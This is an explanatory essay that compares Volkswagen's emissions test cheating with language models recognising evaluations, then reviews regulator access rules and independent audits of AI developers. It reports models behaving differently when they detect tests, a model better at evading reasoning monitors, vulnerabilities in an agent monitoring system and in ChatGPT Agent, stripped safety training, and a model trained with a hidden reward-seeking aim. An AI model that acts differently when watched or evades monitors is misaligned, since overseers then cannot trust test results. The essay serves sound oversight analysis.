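A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a model in the United States. Its application must list every "auxiliary emission control device", which includes any software that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and adjusts the emission controls in response. If a device weakens the controls, the carmaker must justify it. The mandate requires carmakers to disclose what this software does, but not its code. Starting with the 2009 model year, Volkswagen's applications for diesel cars did not disclose software that detected official emissions tests.

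Laboratories test cars on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software compared the distance the car had covered with the time since it started. As long as these matched the curve of a standard test, the emission controls stayed fully on. Otherwise the car switched to a mode that polluted more. Some versions also checked whether the driver was turning the steering wheel, which isn't necessary on rollers.

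In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested them again and was not satisfied. In September 2015, while regulators were refusing to certify its 2016 models, Volkswagen admitted that it had used software to cheat the laboratory tests. About 11 million cars worldwide had this software.

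The road tests exposed the cheating without access to the code, but they did not show how it worked. Contag, Li and colleagues explained the mechanism in *How They Did It* (2017), after analysing the compiled software from the cars' engine computers with the help of technical documents leaked online. They then wrote a tool to look for the same trick elsewhere, and it found a potential defeat device in more than 400 of about 900 software images, spanning eight years. They also examined a Fiat 500X, whose software cut back the cleaning of its exhaust filter system after 26 minutes and 40 seconds of driving, longer than Europe's official test, which lasted just under 20 minutes.

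Bosch wrote the engine software for Volkswagen, and Bosch's documents labelled the test detector as a function related to engine noise. Volkswagen supplied the settings, including the curves that matched the official tests. A regulator with only the source code would have seen an oddly named routine for comparing curves, and would have needed the settings to see what it was for. Contag and his colleagues had both the code and the settings, because the compiled image in a car contains them.

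### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Language models can also notice signs of a test, such as an implausibly neat scenario or a familiar puzzle, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for human readers.

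OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which describes how the company tested the model, reported more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated, according to passages the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had reported that Astra scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but those scores are less reassuring if Astra recognises more of the tests.

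Suppose a model recognises 80 percent of its tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5 percent of the situations it treats as real. Testers will see it misbehave in 1 percent of tests, but it will misbehave close to 5 percent of the time in real use, where it seldom treats a situation as a test.

The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Volkswagen's engineers built their defeat device deliberately, whereas a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Recognising a test is also harmless if the model would have behaved the same way anyway. A defeat device both detects a test and changes behaviour in response. The signs in the system card are evidence of detection, and testers need other evidence to establish whether the model's behaviour changes.

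One way to learn how a model behaves when it doesn't recognize a test is to interfere with its ability to recognize one. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of the idea that a scenario was artificial, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. That experiment required access to the model's weights. Another way is to observe the model in real use or replay real tasks, but outsiders need the company's usage records to do that.

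### What the law lets regulators see

Four sets of rules matter most for frontier models in Europe and the United States, and they differ greatly in what they demand.

| Rules | What the developer provides | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Documents on request, and access to the model for evaluations | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
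| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and notice of serious incidents | The public; the state's Office of Emergency Services for incidents | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar documents, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | The public; a new state office for incidents | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The model itself, up to 30 days before release | The federal government | Voluntary on paper; detailed terms unpublished |

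The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and information from any company that provides a general-purpose model. If these don't establish whether the company is complying, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also do this to investigate a "systemic risk", such as large-scale help with cyberattacks. The Commission can request access through the company's programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code". Article 92 does not mention weights, but its wording seems broad enough to cover them. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

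These powers were four months old at the start of December 2026. The Commission doesn't have to announce a request or publish an evaluation, so outsiders can't tell from its silence whether it has used the powers. The Act also doesn't create an access route for vetted researchers like the one to platform data under the Digital Services Act.

California's SB 53 relies on what companies write about themselves. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a company may use a model for months before selling it. Developers generally have 15 days to report a serious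 incident to the state. Companies can redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must explain each redaction and keep the full version for five years.

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's version of it lets officials inspect weights or training code. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement. Either state can fine a company for a false statement, up to $1 million per violation in California, but someone must first discover that the statement is false.

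The federal government has asked for access to the models themselves. According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 proposed that companies voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and ruled out a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) quotes OpenAI as objecting to such a process becoming the long-term default.

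Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Just Security points out that the order invoked no law that would allow the government to license models. The administration reportedly settled the detailed framework in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which models it covers in practice, what officials test for, or what would make them block a release, whereas a slot machine maker in Nevada can look up the equivalent rules before it applies.

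### What outsiders have found

Government testers have found faults that companies then fixed. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer. An attacker who combined them with a trick for diverting the agent could take over other websites where the user was logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had access to unpublished details of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, reported more than a dozen weaknesses.

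In 2026 two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found vulnerabilities, according to a news summary on Bot Mutiny's page *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the system in use, but METR has not verified the fixes.

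METR's work at Anthropic has gone deepest into a company's records. In May, METR (2026) published its review of Anthropic's February risk report. In that report, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to automate research. The reviewers found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". They accepted the conclusion because of other evidence but thought the report itself did not establish it.

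METR then examined whether AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. If it is, each model helps to build the next, and outsiders have less time to find problems before a stronger model arrives. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed around 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR staff neither requested nor received access to try unreleased models.

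METR's main measure combined many benchmark scores into one index. It estimated that since October 2025 the index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's overall judgment was "around twice", though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the present acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

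These figures cover tasks with clear right answers. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how well they apply to messier work.

In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa writes that in the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

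The August sentence and METR's headline figure measure slightly different things. Suppose progress has gone from one unit a year to two, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the extra unit. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 units a year, so AI is multiplying it by about 1.7. "Around twice as fast" and "not yet by a factor of 2" could therefore both be true. The fairer complaint is that Anthropic gave the public a firmer statement than it gave METR. That mattered because the company's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

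METR published both documents on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic did not credit METR in the filing, though the timing could suggest a connection.

Readers cannot check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence removed, such as estimates of algorithmic progress. Halfway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing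 power between safety and making models more capable.

The terms had nevertheless improved. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of a review published in October, though it made no redactions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR took no payment for the November assessment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, so it was less dependent on the company than a voting machine laboratory is on its client. But it needs companies to invite it back, and acknowledged that it could lose access if it criticised redactions. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague check that person's work.

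### The case for public release

Anyone can test a model whose weights are public, without asking the developer's permission or accepting its redactions. The developer cannot withdraw access after an embarrassing result. Meta, DeepSeek and other developers have published weights, and a few research groups, such as the Allen Institute for AI, have also published training data and code.

Publishing training data has allowed outsiders to find serious faults in it. LAION, a German non-profit, published an index of more than five billion images, which developers used to train image generators. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the index contained links to child abuse images, and other organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the index and released a cleaned version the following year. Researchers could not have checked a private collection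 in this way.

Public weights also let outsiders test whether a service's output matches that of the model it claims to run. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared Meta's published Llama models with 31 commercial services that claimed to run them, and found that 11 gave measurably different output. Customers of those 11 services could have been relying on safety tests of a model they were not using.

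Nobody can take back model weights once they are published. In 2023 Lermen and colleagues removed most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 model with less than $200 of computing. If a model could help plan a serious cyberattack, publishing its weights would give attackers that capability without the safeguards. This is a good reason not to require companies to publish the weights of the most dangerous models, but it does not justify hiding system instructions or a list of incidents, which are useful to readers and of little use to attackers once the company has fixed the fault.

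### The case for confidential access

Regulators or independent auditors can examine a model's weights and records without making them public. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that this works better than ordinary testing. Anthropic researchers trained a model with the secret aim of doing whatever it predicted the scoring system used in training would reward. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learned that the scoring system rewarded this.

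Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong. The three that had the weights and training data found the hidden aim, and the team that could only converse with the model did not. The sample was small, and Anthropic had planted the fault, so there was certain to be something to find. But the result fits the Volkswagen case, where tests could reveal a discrepancy but explaining it required the contents of the engine computer.

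*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) sets out four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited access up to continuous checks that would hold even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were well short of the top level because the company could decline METR's requests. Since October, Anthropic has given a METR team what *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) calls "employee-like access". *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six people have company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions.

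When access is confidential, the public has to trust the auditor, and companies currently choose their auditors and decide what those auditors see. Mackenzie Arnold, managing director of the legal research group LawAI, has called for mandatory incident reports and a power to investigate, because voluntary reports have proved insufficient. A legal power would also let auditors criticise a company without worrying that it won't invite them back.

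Government access has its own dangers. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models as arbitrary and suspects that officials were punishing the company over an earlier dispute about military use. Inspectors who can block a product need published criteria and an appeals process. AEI, a conservative think tank, opposes all government vetting, arguing that it would protect established companies and shut out new ones. That objection is stronger against licensing every release than against inspecting the few companies that build the largest models.

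### The case for limited disclosure

Developers have better grounds for secrecy than most of the owners in earlier cases. Spain's electricity discount software was worth nothing to a competitor, but a short description of a better training method could save a rival months of work. Anyone who copies a frontier model's weights gets a product that was very expensive to train. And if AI development is moving dangerously fast, publishing the methods that speed it up would increase the danger, since developers that take few precautions would benefit as much as careful ones.

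Companies can also point to what they already disclose. Mowshowitz began *Anthropic Risk Report* as a sceptic of such reports but found that Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming. A company facing penalties for every admission might write less candidly.

These arguments are much weaker when the recipient has to keep the information confidential, as with other trade secrets. Judges settled such disputes over DNA software, whereas Anthropic decided which of METR's evidence to remove. METR had seen that evidence and could object, but nobody could overrule the company.

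On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not supply the missing information because it was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify, and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that Anthropic could show the committee the report in confidence even if there was a case against publishing it, and asked for a copy by 11 December.
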